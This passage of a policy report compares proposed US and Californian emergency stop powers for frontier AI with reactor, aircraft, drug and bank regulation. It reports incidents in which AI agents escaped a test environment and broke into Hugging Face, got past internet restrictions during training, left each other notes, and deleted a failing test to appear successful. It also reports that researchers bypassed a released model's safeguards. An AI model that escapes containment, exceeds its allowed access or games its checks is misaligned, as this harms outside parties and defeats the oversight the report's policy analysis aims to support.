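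The FRONTIER Act keeps ordinary legal challenges out of court for much longer. The Secretary of Commerce can first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, but the Secretary or someone the Secretary chooses conducts it. That person has 30 days from the request to decide. Courts cannot review the provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, unless the developer claims a constitutional violation.

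If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, there may never be a final order for a court to review. The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended without a judge reviewing the evidence. The bill does offer some protection in the meantime. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, must send Congress a copy of the order within three days, and can't issue another similar provisional order without materially different facts. But at $20 million a day, a mistaken order that lasted the full 45 days would cost $900 million.

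Under ARI, the order lapses after 72 hours unless the government has asked a court to extend it. If the government asks in time, the order stays in force while the court considers the case on a fast schedule, but lapses if the court doesn't rule within a set period, whose length ARI leaves open. The stop could therefore last much longer than 72 hours.

Under California's proposal, the developer would have to ask a court for a temporary injunction. Anthropic or OpenAI could do that overnight. A small developer might not have the lawyers, so a weak order could last longer against it than against a large company. ARI's rule avoids this problem because the government has to justify every order it wants to keep.

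### How much evidence is enough?

An official in an emergency can't wait for studies that need hundreds or thousands of runs, like those discussed in the section on testing. It makes sense to require little evidence for a stop of a few days and much more for a long one. If a stop costs $20 million a day, a mistaken three-day stop costs $60 million, and testers can use those days to find out whether the danger is real.

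Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. For a final order, the Secretary must also write down the facts and reasons and, if the department has published test methods for that kind of danger, apply them. At the developer's hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill doesn't define "adequate". A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so a judge who merely thought the Secretary was probably wrong would have to leave it in place.

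When American courts review agencies, ARI's term "substantial evidence" has a settled meaning. It is enough evidence that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion, which is less than proof that the conclusion is more likely than not. According to UA.News, California's report would require "compelling evidence" before the first order. The legislature would have to define that phrase, but it suggests a demanding test, which may be too strict for a decision that an official has to make within hours. "Credible evidence" would be a much lower standard.

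The Kill Switch Act states no standard of evidence. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and then determine that an incident has happened, but doesn't need their agreement. The FRONTIER Act likewise requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult the department's under secretary for AI security, but not to follow the advice. Neither bill lets a technical expert block an order that rests on a misunderstanding of the test results.

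### What counts as an emergency?

The Kill Switch Act, Lieu and Moran's bill, has lower damage thresholds than Anthropic's draft, but it counts only harm that the AI system has already caused. Its thresholds are 10 deaths and $100 million in damage, compared with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and more than $1 billion in damage in Anthropic's draft. That draft also counts harm that hasn't happened yet if it is foreseeable and imminent, so the Act's lower figures don't necessarily make it stricter on developers.

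Suppose intelligence officers learn that a criminal group is about to use a model to attack hospitals, which could kill hundreds of people. Anthropic's draft would let a judge order a suspension. Under the Kill Switch Act's damage trigger, the Secretary would have to wait until ten people had died or losses had reached $100 million. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the power as covering a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill lets the Secretary act only after an incident. The bill's routine rules could require companies to prepare measures for a "credible risk" of an incident, though the Secretary could not order a company to use them based on that risk alone.

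The Kill Switch Act covers some harms that Anthropic's draft would miss. If a coding agent deleted the wrong files and stopped a chain of factories for a week, the losses could exceed $100 million, but they would be far below $1 billion and involve no weapon, cyberattack or escape. However, the Act counts deaths but not injuries, so an accident that killed five people and seriously injured 200 would not meet its damage trigger unless the economic loss did.

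The Kill Switch Act's other triggers don't require any harm, and one of them is very broad. It defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, outside structured testing. The bill's examples are alarming, such as a system gaining access to its own weights, but the definition is not limited to them. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work is also pursuing an unintended goal. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary issue an order over behaviour that many companies see every week. The order would have to be proportionate, so shutting down the whole service over a deleted test should fail in court, but a mild order might survive.

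Neither Anthropic's draft nor the FRONTIER Act specifies how likely a disaster must be to justify an emergency stop. The FRONTIER Act refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" without giving a probability. A 1% chance of a $2 billion loss might seem material to an official but remote to a judge. Congress could leave the threshold to case-by-case judgement, but it would help to require the Secretary to estimate the probability in the order, so that the judge and the company have a specific figure to examine.

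Cimino said that Anthropic had copied its damage threshold from California law, and conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the number. Zvi recalls that opponents of lower thresholds used to describe nightmare scenarios in which such thresholds caught the wrong things. He argues that the Hugging Face break-in now shows how the thresholds work in practice, and he is disappointed that Anthropic kept them so high.

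### Case one: an unreleased model escapes a test

In July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The Kill Switch Act was a response to incidents like this, but it might not apply to this one.

- It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI was running a structured test. The government could reply that red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment and that the agents had left it, but the bill doesn't define other structured testing.
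- It covers a company only if it makes the technology available to outsiders. OpenAI never offered customers the research model that did most of the damage. The Secretary would have to argue that OpenAI's other products make it a covered company and that the law then applies to all its large systems.
- It requires $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. If each model counts separately, no new model could qualify in its first year, however dangerous it was.

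The Secretary of Homeland Security must update the definitions by rule every year, so the department could settle the last two points without a new statute. The testing exclusion is in a different definition, which the bill doesn't require the Secretary to update, so Congress should fix it before passing the bill. It could do so with one sentence that ends the exclusion when a system affects a computer that its owner has not agreed to include in the test.

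The Kill Switch Act may apply better to what happened two months earlier, in May, when OpenAI's agents left each other notes and reached the internet without permission during training. Training is not obviously structured testing, and the agents were pursuing goals that OpenAI did not intend. If the research model's status were not an obstacle, the Secretary could have ordered a proportionate response before the break-in. But the Secretary might not have found out in time, because a company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

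The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers development and internal use, and it covers autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The obstacle is its damage threshold, because the Secretary would have to find that the agents presented an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. About 700 agents attacking a company that distributes software to much of the AI industry might have met that test while the attack was under way, but the risk would have been much harder to call imminent once OpenAI had contained them. A valid order would also have applied to any modified version of the model and to later models trained largely on its output.

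Anthropic's draft has the same damage threshold, but a stop would also have to wait for a judge. Cimino says the draft lets the court halt internal use and requires a developer to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Zvi, who is otherwise harshly critical, calls the power over internal use a big improvement. Independent evaluators who find an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it, which is longer than the break-in lasted.

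ARI's blueprint fits this case better than the two bills and Anthropic's draft because it treats internal use as deployment and lets officials act against severe harm without a billion-dollar threshold. ARI would also have developers write the conditions for stopping into their safety frameworks, so OpenAI might have had to halt the test under its own rules before any official knew about it. California's trigger, a serious risk of losing human control, would probably fit as well. The state wants its standards to apply throughout training and development, but its recommendation on shutdowns refers only to models. A statute would need to specify that it covers unreleased ones.

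None of these orders could have stopped the break-in unless the government had known about it. OpenAI itself did not connect the attack to its agents until a week after the attack ended. An emergency power over internal systems therefore depends on monitoring and prompt reporting, which belong in the routine limits.

### Case two: someone bypasses a released model's safeguards

In June, Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards on Fable 5, and the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict the model. The Kill Switch Act would probably not have given the Secretary of Homeland Security power to act. No one had died or reported large losses, and the model had not resisted a shutdown. The bill's definition of loss of control seems aimed at systems that act on their own, and Fable 5 was following a user's instructions, though the government might have argued that the definition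 applied because the model served a purpose Anthropic did not intend. The bill's revenue test could also have ruled out the case, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the Commerce Department's order.

The FRONTIER Act could apply, but two of its clauses could support opposite conclusions. One requires the danger to come from weapons help that is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that GPT-5.5 and other public models gave the same help. The other exempts information only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". The government could have replied that Congress did not want one AI model's dangerous abilities to excuse another's. Anthropic's best evidence in June was its comparison with other models, so the outcome could have depended on which clause a court considered more important.

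The FRONTIER Act would have improved the procedure. Lutnick's letter contained no detailed explanation and no test for lifting the restrictions. Under the bill, the order would have had to describe the danger, set a timetable for compliance, state the conditions for lifting the restrictions and explain how Anthropic could fix the problem, if a fix was possible. The Secretary could also have limited the order to particular uses, such as searching code for vulnerabilities, or made it apply only until a specified safeguard was in place. Either limit would have matched the danger much more closely than a rule based on nationality.

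Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to take its evidence to a judge on a Friday evening. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and if the judge had heard no more than that, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online. That would have been the right result if Anthropic's account is accurate, but if the bypass had opened up the model's full hacking ability, attackers could have used it over the weekend.

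ARI's rule would have allowed the stop at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June but required the government to ask a court for an extension by the same time on Monday 15 June. The department didn't lift the last restrictions until 30 June, so a judge would have seen the evidence about two weeks before they ended. California's approach would also have allowed an immediate order, but only with compelling evidence and only if the government used the least restrictive measure that worked. A new classifier eventually solved the problem, which suggests that a total shutdown would have been hard to defend for long.

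### Other routes to a stop

Limits on an emergency power do little to protect developers if officials can use another law instead. The FRONTIER Act therefore makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and an order that breaks this rule is unenforceable. But the rule applies only if that risk is the official's reason for the order. Lutnick's letter cited the possible diversion of Anthropic's models to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could cite the same ground and deny that the order had anything to do with a catastrophe, and the developer would then have to prove the real reason in court.

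Anthropic's draft has a similar clause. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would prohibit any other federal agency or officer from halting a model independently. Cimino, however, says the draft doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. The two statements are compatible only if an export control doesn't count as halting a model, but an export control had the effect of halting Fable 5.

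States could also order emergency stops. The FRONTIER Act would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Scott Peters, a cosponsor, defends uniform national standards over fifty different state laws, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. The bill does not list emergency shutdowns, so California could arguably still adopt its proposed shutdown power. But the bill would block the state's planned audits and incident reports, which would supply much of the evidence needed to use that power. Cimino said Anthropic would revise its own draft to make clear that states keep a role in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. ARI would let states go further than the federal minimum.

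The bills' coverage also affects who could receive an order. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Representative Scott Franklin defends the act as aimed at only a handful of companies, but that is true only of its heaviest duties. The emergency power's wider coverage seems right, since a small company's model can be just as dangerous. However, the Commerce Department can only raise the compute threshold, not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and the bill would give the department no emergency power over them.

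### How a stop ends

The Kill Switch Act sets no end date for a stop order and doesn't require the Secretary to lift it when the danger has passed. Unless the company wins in court or persuades the Secretary, the stop could continue indefinitely. The bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights and records, which investigators would need to find the cause. California's plan would require the state's emergency services office to investigate after every shutdown and update the state's safety guidance.

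The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to lift an order as soon as its stated conditions are met or the risk is no longer imminent. A developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time. The government therefore has to justify continuing the stop, which is appropriate for a restriction that is supposed to be temporary.

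If an emergency order ends automatically, a dangerous model could return simply because officials missed a deadline or a court was slow. ARI's version is more exposed to this risk, since its order lapses if the court doesn't rule in time. A statute could reduce the risk by requiring the court to decide before the deadline and allowing one short extension if it can't. It could also let the regulator set ordinary operating limits on the model before the emergency order ends. The model could then return with fewer tools or only for vetted users, and officials would not have to keep declaring an emergency to prevent a full release.

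## What do reactors, aircraft, medicines and banks show about adjustable limits?

Regulators of reactors, aircraft, medicines and banks have long held standing powers to set and revise operating limits. Their record shows that they can change a limit quickly when the law specifies in advance what triggers a change. Adjustable limits work best when officials can measure the danger, learn of failures and judge the evidence for themselves. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

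### Reactors: limits written into the licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States and includes operating limits, called technical specifications, in each plant's licence. The plant's owner proposes these limits based on its own safety analysis and summarises its reasons, and the NRC may add more. The governing rule is 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *Technical specifications*).

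The rule separates two kinds of limit. A safety limit is a bound on a physical quantity, such as a temperature or pressure, that protects the barriers holding radioactive material in. If a reactor exceeds one, the owner must shut it down, find the cause and wait for the NRC's permission to restart. A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant can run safely. If the equipment falls short, the owner must shut down or take a remedial step that the licence allows, but the rule doesn't require the NRC's permission to carry on once the equipment meets the condition again.

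A reactor owner that wants a different limit applies for a licence amendment. According to the NRC, the public then has 30 days to comment and 60 days to request a hearing, while NRC staff review the safety case. The NRC can issue the amendment before any hearing if it finds that the change involves no "significant hazards consideration". This means the change wouldn't significantly raise the probability or consequences of an accident, make a new kind of accident possible, or significantly reduce a margin of safety.

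These tests make it harder to loosen a limit, but they do not forbid it. A reactor's owner may still ask for a change that significantly reduces a safety margin, but the NRC must offer the public a hearing first. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a ban on lowering safety margins for AI, which would be stricter than the rules for nuclear power.

Unit 2 of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut cools its safety equipment with seawater from Long Island Sound. In 2012 its licence required a shutdown if the water rose above 75°F (24°C). After the hottest July on record in the contiguous United States, the owner, Dominion, forecast that the water would pass the limit at about 5 p.m. on 10 August. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued an emergency amendment that day. NRC's *Millstone Power Station Unit 2* (2012) shows that the amendment kept the 75°F limit but changed how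 the plant measured the temperature. Instead of using the highest valid reading, the plant could now average several thermometers when the water was evenly mixed. Before approving the change, NRC staff checked the error calculations in detail, including whether a transmitter was compatible with its sensor.

The plant still had to shut down despite the new method. *Millstone Unit 2 TS Required Shutdown* (Bellamy, 2012), an internal email, reports that the water temperature reached the 75°F limit on Saturday night, fell, and reached it again at 8:30 on Sunday morning. The reactor was in hot standby by 1:46 p.m., within the six hours allowed. Because the licence already specified what had to happen at the limit, nobody had to argue that weekend about whether the water was dangerous.

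The unit stayed shut for 11 days, and Dominion had to buy replacement power. Dominion asked for a limit of 80°F in May 2013 and got it in April 2014. The Day's *Millstone 2 may now use warmer cooling water* reports that the NRC had checked, among other things, whether the backup diesel generators could still shed enough heat for up to 30 days after a severe accident. The only change to the plant was more sensitive thermometers. The equipment could probably have coped with warmer water in August 2012, but nobody had yet shown this to the NRC.

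The NRC took less than a month to approve a better measurement and 11 months to approve a higher limit. The agency says it similarly aims to review a large increase in a reactor's power within 12 months, but an increase that comes from measuring the power more precisely within 6. An AI regulator could likewise reward developers for better tests, since a more precise estimate of a model's failure rate may justify a looser limit even if the model hasn't changed.

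### Aircraft: the certifier acts last

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an airliner, a step called type certification, before airlines can fly it in the United States. If the FAA later finds a danger, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which binds everyone who operates that type. A directive may require an inspection, a new part or a different procedure. The FAA can also ground the whole fleet.

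Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' input. It relied on a single sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added pilot instructions to the flight manual. In December, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

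China and Indonesia grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Union and India followed on 12 March, when the US regulator, the FAA, still held that it had no basis for a grounding. Canada acted on 13 March, and the United States followed a few hours later, citing satellite data and crash-site evidence that linked the two accidents. The FAA, which had certified the plane, was the last major regulator to ground it. The others had less information about the design but had not approved it themselves. If an AI model's home government hesitates in the same way, other governments could at least restrict the service in their own markets.

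The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to about 1,500 Boeing employees, as American law allows, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the plane's horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A panel of international regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. In September 2020 the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness as well as the FAA's weak oversight.

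Delegation is hard to avoid when a company knows its product much better than the government does, as is the case with AI developers. The MAX case suggests that a regulator that delegates must at least be told when the product changes after the first assessment. For example, an AI developer that relied on a verifier's report would have to notify the regulator before giving the model new tools or letting it work longer without supervision.

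The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, 20 months after imposing it. Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors, limit it to one activation each time the sensors detected a steep angle, and ensure that pilots could always overpower it. Airlines had to install the software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors, fly each plane without passengers and train pilots in a simulator. FAA inspectors, rather than Boeing's staff, approved each newly built MAX for flight. An inspector could check every one of these conditions because investigators knew what had gone wrong.

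After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA put a limit on Boeing itself, capping production of the plane at 38 a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, after reviewing Boeing's factories. A regulator of AI developers could similarly restrict how many agents a company runs at once until the company improves its controls.

### Medicines: four years to withdraw a drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine for stated uses on the basis of clinical trials. It can later change the label, restrict who may prescribe or dispense the drug, or withdraw approval. For example, only certified doctors may prescribe thalidomide and only certified pharmacies may dispense it, because it causes severe birth defects. Such restrictions resemble access tiers for AI. The FDA can also lift them. In 2025 it ended a programme that had tied the supply of clozapine,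 a schizophrenia drug, to reports of patients' blood tests, after deciding that the programme was no longer necessary.

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long it can take to withdraw a medicine. In February 2011 the FDA granted it accelerated approval, which lets a medicine be sold on early evidence that it will probably help. The first trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks, which the FDA considered reasonably likely to mean healthier babies. As a condition of approval, the maker had to run a second trial to confirm the benefit.

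That trial was nearly four times larger, and it failed in 2019. Makena neither reduced premature births nor improved the babies' health, according to the FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020. The maker asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, and both sides could submit further arguments until 6 March 2023. The FDA withdrew Makena and its generic versions on 6 April, about four years after the failed trial. Craven (2023) points out in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* that the withdrawal came two and a half years after the agency first proposed it.

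Makena's maker had the burden of proof throughout. The FDA reasoned that no level of risk was justified because nobody had shown that the drug worked. But the maker could keep selling Makena during the dispute, so the burden of proof did little to protect patients until the dispute was over. Anyone drafting an AI law has to decide both who must prove the case and whether the product stays in use during a dispute. The FRONTIER Act, one of the House bills in the previous section, makes the opposite choices. The government must justify the order, but the model stays off while the developer contests it.

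Withdrawal didn't remove the doses that doctors and pharmacies already had, and the FDA acknowledged that some doctors might use them up. Open-weight models pose a worse version of this problem, because downloaded copies don't run out as drug supplies do.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs with accelerated approval and let it require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval. An AI regulator could go further by approving a model's use on early evidence, setting a date for the follow-up test, and ending the approval automatically if the developer misses the date or the model fails the test.

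### Banks: a buffer that officials can release in a day

Banks fund part of their lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under the UK's countercyclical capital buffer, banks must hold extra capital when lending is growing dangerously and can use it in a downturn. The buffer rate is a percentage of a bank's UK loans and other assets, weighted by risk. A bank with £100 billion of these risk-weighted assets needs £1 billion of extra capital for each percentage point. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee reviews the rate every quarter.

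The committee looks at several indicators, including how far the ratio of credit to national income has risen above its trend. It must consider that gap but does not have to follow it. Mehta calls this arrangement "guided discretion" and proposes copying it for similar buffers on AI. An increase in the buffer normally takes effect after 12 months, so that banks have time to raise the capital, while a cut takes effect immediately.

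In early 2020 the rate was 1%, and banks were preparing for an increase to 2% that December. On 11 March, as the pandemic spread, the committee cut the rate to zero and cancelled the increase. It estimated that the cut could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. In December 2021 it announced that the rate would return to 1% a year later, and in July 2022 that it would rise to 2% from July 2023. It needed no new statute for any of these changes.

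It is hard to tell whether the release worked. British banks lent heavily to businesses in the spring of 2020, but the government guaranteed roughly £80 billion of pandemic loans, and many of those would probably have gone ahead without the release. The large banks also ended 2020 with higher capital ratios than they had at the start, so they didn't run down the capital the committee had freed. The best evidence for the idea behind the release is indirect. In a 2022 working paper for the European Central Bank, Couaillier and colleagues found that euro-area banks close to their required buffers lent less during the pandemic than banks with more room. If banks avoid dipping below a requirement even when regulators allow it, lowering the requirement should help, but this doesn't show how much lending the British release added.

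The four cases moved at very different speeds.

| Case | Time to tighten the limit | Time to loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Millstone 2 | Hours, under a rule written in advance | 11 months from the request |
| 737 MAX | 4½ months after the first crash, 3 days after the second | 20 months |
| Makena | 4 years after the failed trial | Did not happen |
| UK bank buffer | Usually 12 months' notice | Same day |

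The banking timetable would be too slow for AI. A year's notice suits banks because capital takes time to raise and credit booms last for years, but a new AI model can change the danger in a day. Mehta accepts this and proposes measuring AI progress over weeks or a few quarters. Millstone's licence is a better example for tightening limits, because the owner knew in advance which reading would require a shutdown and how many hours it would have to act.

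### What the limits have cost

On 1 July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to loosen much of its system for regulating reactors. Many of its limits on temperature, pressure or dose reflect what engineers knew when the agency wrote them. Reactor owners may also need a licence amendment to use a better method of analysis than the one in their safety report. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the proposal would let companies justify alternatives to fixed limits and make more low-risk changes without prior approval. The NRC cites the construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where some of the design changes that needed approval "may not have been important to safety". It suggests that more flexibility could reduce delays.

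The NRC knows its own rules unusually well, but it criticized them while carrying out a presidential order to overhaul them. On the same day, it proposed the opposite change for radiation. It would replace the broad principle that exposure should be "as low as is reasonably achievable" with explicit numerical limits, because officials thought the principle had led to open-ended demands at very low doses. Specific rules and broad principles can both become too strict, for different reasons.

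Patients can die waiting for a medicine to be approved. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved under the scheme and later withdrew for safety reasons had taken away at most about 56,000. The estimates depend on how much benefit one attributes to each new drug, but the gap is wide. Much of the gain came from giving the regulator more staff, which suggests that regulators can reduce delays without weakening their standards.

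Limits on banks have pushed some of the risk elsewhere. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) studied British capital requirements from 1998 to 2007 and found that banks lent less when their requirements rose. Foreign banks' branches in the UK, which did not face the same requirements, lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction. A limit on closed AI models could similarly lose some of its effect if users moved to open-weight or foreign models.

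The 737 MAX shows the opposite mistake. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, but most of that came from certifying a faulty design and fixing it late. An earlier and narrower limit, such as a temporary grounding after the first crash, would also have been expensive, but it could have saved the 157 people killed in the second.

### Does frontier AI have what these regimes rely on?

**Measurable quantities.** Two competent inspectors will read nearly the same temperature from a thermometer. An AI measurement can change more than twentyfold depending on how testers count cheating, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Mehta argues that banks' risk weights are also estimates, and supervisors still find them useful. That is fair, but banks have decades of records on bad loans, while several weights in Mehta's own measures are placeholders.

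A regulator could avoid part of this problem by borrowing the limiting condition for operation, which concerns the protective equipment rather than the danger itself. OpenAI didn't run its monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A rule could forbid cyber tests unless the company's monitors are working, its logs are intact and someone on duty can stop the test. Officials could check all three without measuring how capable or well behaved the model is. Reactor owners must also test their safety equipment regularly, and a regulator could similarly require AI companies to stage harmless escape attempts and record whether the alarm sounds.

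Failure mechanisms are better understood in reactors and aircraft than in AI models. Engineers can calculate how warm water affects a reactor's diesel generator, and they traced the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to a sensor and a piece of software. Nobody can calculate from a model's weights what it will do on a new task. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, which warned that stopping the July incident gives no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

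The FDA approves some drugs without anyone fully understanding how they work, because trials show what the drugs do to patients. An AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested, and its developer can change it every few weeks. Officials would therefore have to repeat trials of AI models often, and the results would be weaker evidence of how the models behave outside the test.

**Mandatory incident data.** Reactor owners who exceed a safety limit must notify the NRC and explain the cause. Airliners carry flight recorders, and official investigators examine crashes. The EU and California require some AI incident reports. Mehta would have two American bodies collect and examine such reports, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and its model-testing centre, CAISI, but he notes that neither can compel developers to file them. Reports can help other companies as well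 as officials. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that only after OpenAI had disclosed its incident did Anthropic search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and discover its models' break-ins.

Companies and regulators can have the data they need and still fail to draw the right conclusion. OpenAI's staff did not understand the warnings they had before the Hugging Face break-in. The FAA still waited after a crash and an alarming estimate from its own analysts. An AI law should therefore specify in advance what must happen when certain reports come in, as Millstone's licence did for a certain temperature.

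**Expert staff.** The NRC could approve Millstone's new measuring method quickly because it employed people who could find a doubtful component in the calculations. The agency has since lost staff, and the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Government AI institutes already have capable testers, but they would need many more to check every frontier developer, and they would have to compete with those developers to hire them.

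Even if all four conditions were met, AI would differ from the older cases in ways that no agency could remove. People who want to misuse a model look for gaps in the rules, a problem that doesn't arise with a natural hazard such as seawater. Some models can also be copied onto a laptop, which is impossible with a reactor. Regulators in the four older fields have had decades to learn, often from disasters. The comparison also leaves out attempts at regulation that failed and disappeared.

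In a broader survey, Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older control mechanisms and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. The same caution applies here, because the survey covers only mechanisms that survived and so can't tell us whether starting small usually succeeds. Still, it shows that a government need not design a complete system before it imposes its first limit. A requirement to keep the monitors running during dangerous tests would be a modest first limit.

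## Would a standing power work better than the alternatives?

A standing power would let an official change how a developer behaves before harm occurs, whether or not the developer agrees. None of the main alternatives does this for new dangers. They are better for other purposes, such as compensating victims or finding out what a company is doing, and most would work better if the government also had this power.

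The case for the power has five premises: some AI risks fall on outsiders, developers won't always keep to their own limits, legislatures are too slow to deal with each problem themselves, acting in a crisis is worse without rules than with them, and a regulator can become competent enough to use the power well. The evidence is strongest for the premise about outsiders and weakest for the one about competence.

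### Risks that fall on outsiders

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's July test, yet OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A company that bears only part of a loss has a reason to spend too little on preventing it. In the invented example from the section on testing, a limit costing $80 million would halve the expected loss from a $10 billion cyberattack, so it was worth imposing if the probability of the attack was above 1.6%. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, the limit would be worth its cost to the developer only if the probability was above 16%. Between 1.6% and 16%, the developer would expect to lose money by adopting a limit that benefits society as a whole.

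Some opponents of a central regulator agree that developers should bear some of the costs of misuse. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) imagines agents that commit 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law dealt only with the people who used the agents, the police would have to pursue each case, while the developer would have little duty to prevent more. Ball concludes that any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful share of such costs. This doesn't settle which system to choose, because liability could also make developers bear them.

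### Do developers keep to their own limits?

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

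The change is defensible, because a careful developer that pauses alone may only let a less careful one get ahead. But it makes Anthropic's commitment weakest when the race is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. California's SB 53 would not prevent such a change.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI also showed restraint in 2026. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August. In another incident on 20 September, an agent in training got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses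 internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These cases show that restraint is possible despite competition. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model. The training pauses are weaker evidence, since they followed incidents and the companies themselves decided when it was safe to resume. By 1 December, AISI had already published tests of a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

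Nobody outside the companies knows how often they found a similar problem and carried on. These cases also don't show what either company would do if a pause had to last a year while a rival caught up. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multiyear commitments. A company with such commitments can afford to pause for a few weeks much more easily than for a year.

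Legal pressure may also partly explain the restraint. By September the Commerce Department had restricted two of Anthropic's models, and the European Commission had begun sending requests for information. Companies that expect regulation have a reason to look careful, so their conduct in 2026 may not show how they would behave if they no longer expected it.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their safety commitments in the past two years. It gives no examples, and ARI is campaigning for binding standards, so Anthropic's documented change is stronger evidence. If Anthropic dropped its promise because rivals had made no similar one, a rule that also bound its American rivals would remove much of the reason for dropping it, though not the fear of falling behind China.

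### Congress in 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities motivated her to support the bill.

The draft's sponsors split it up because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that eleven bills containing most of the package had passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, was pending in another committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, and called the process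 "frustratingly slow".

On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. One of them, Sam Liccardo, said he had not seen a serious AI bill come to the floor. The House had passed a bill on AI export controls in January, but by early December Congress had not enacted any law on frontier safety.

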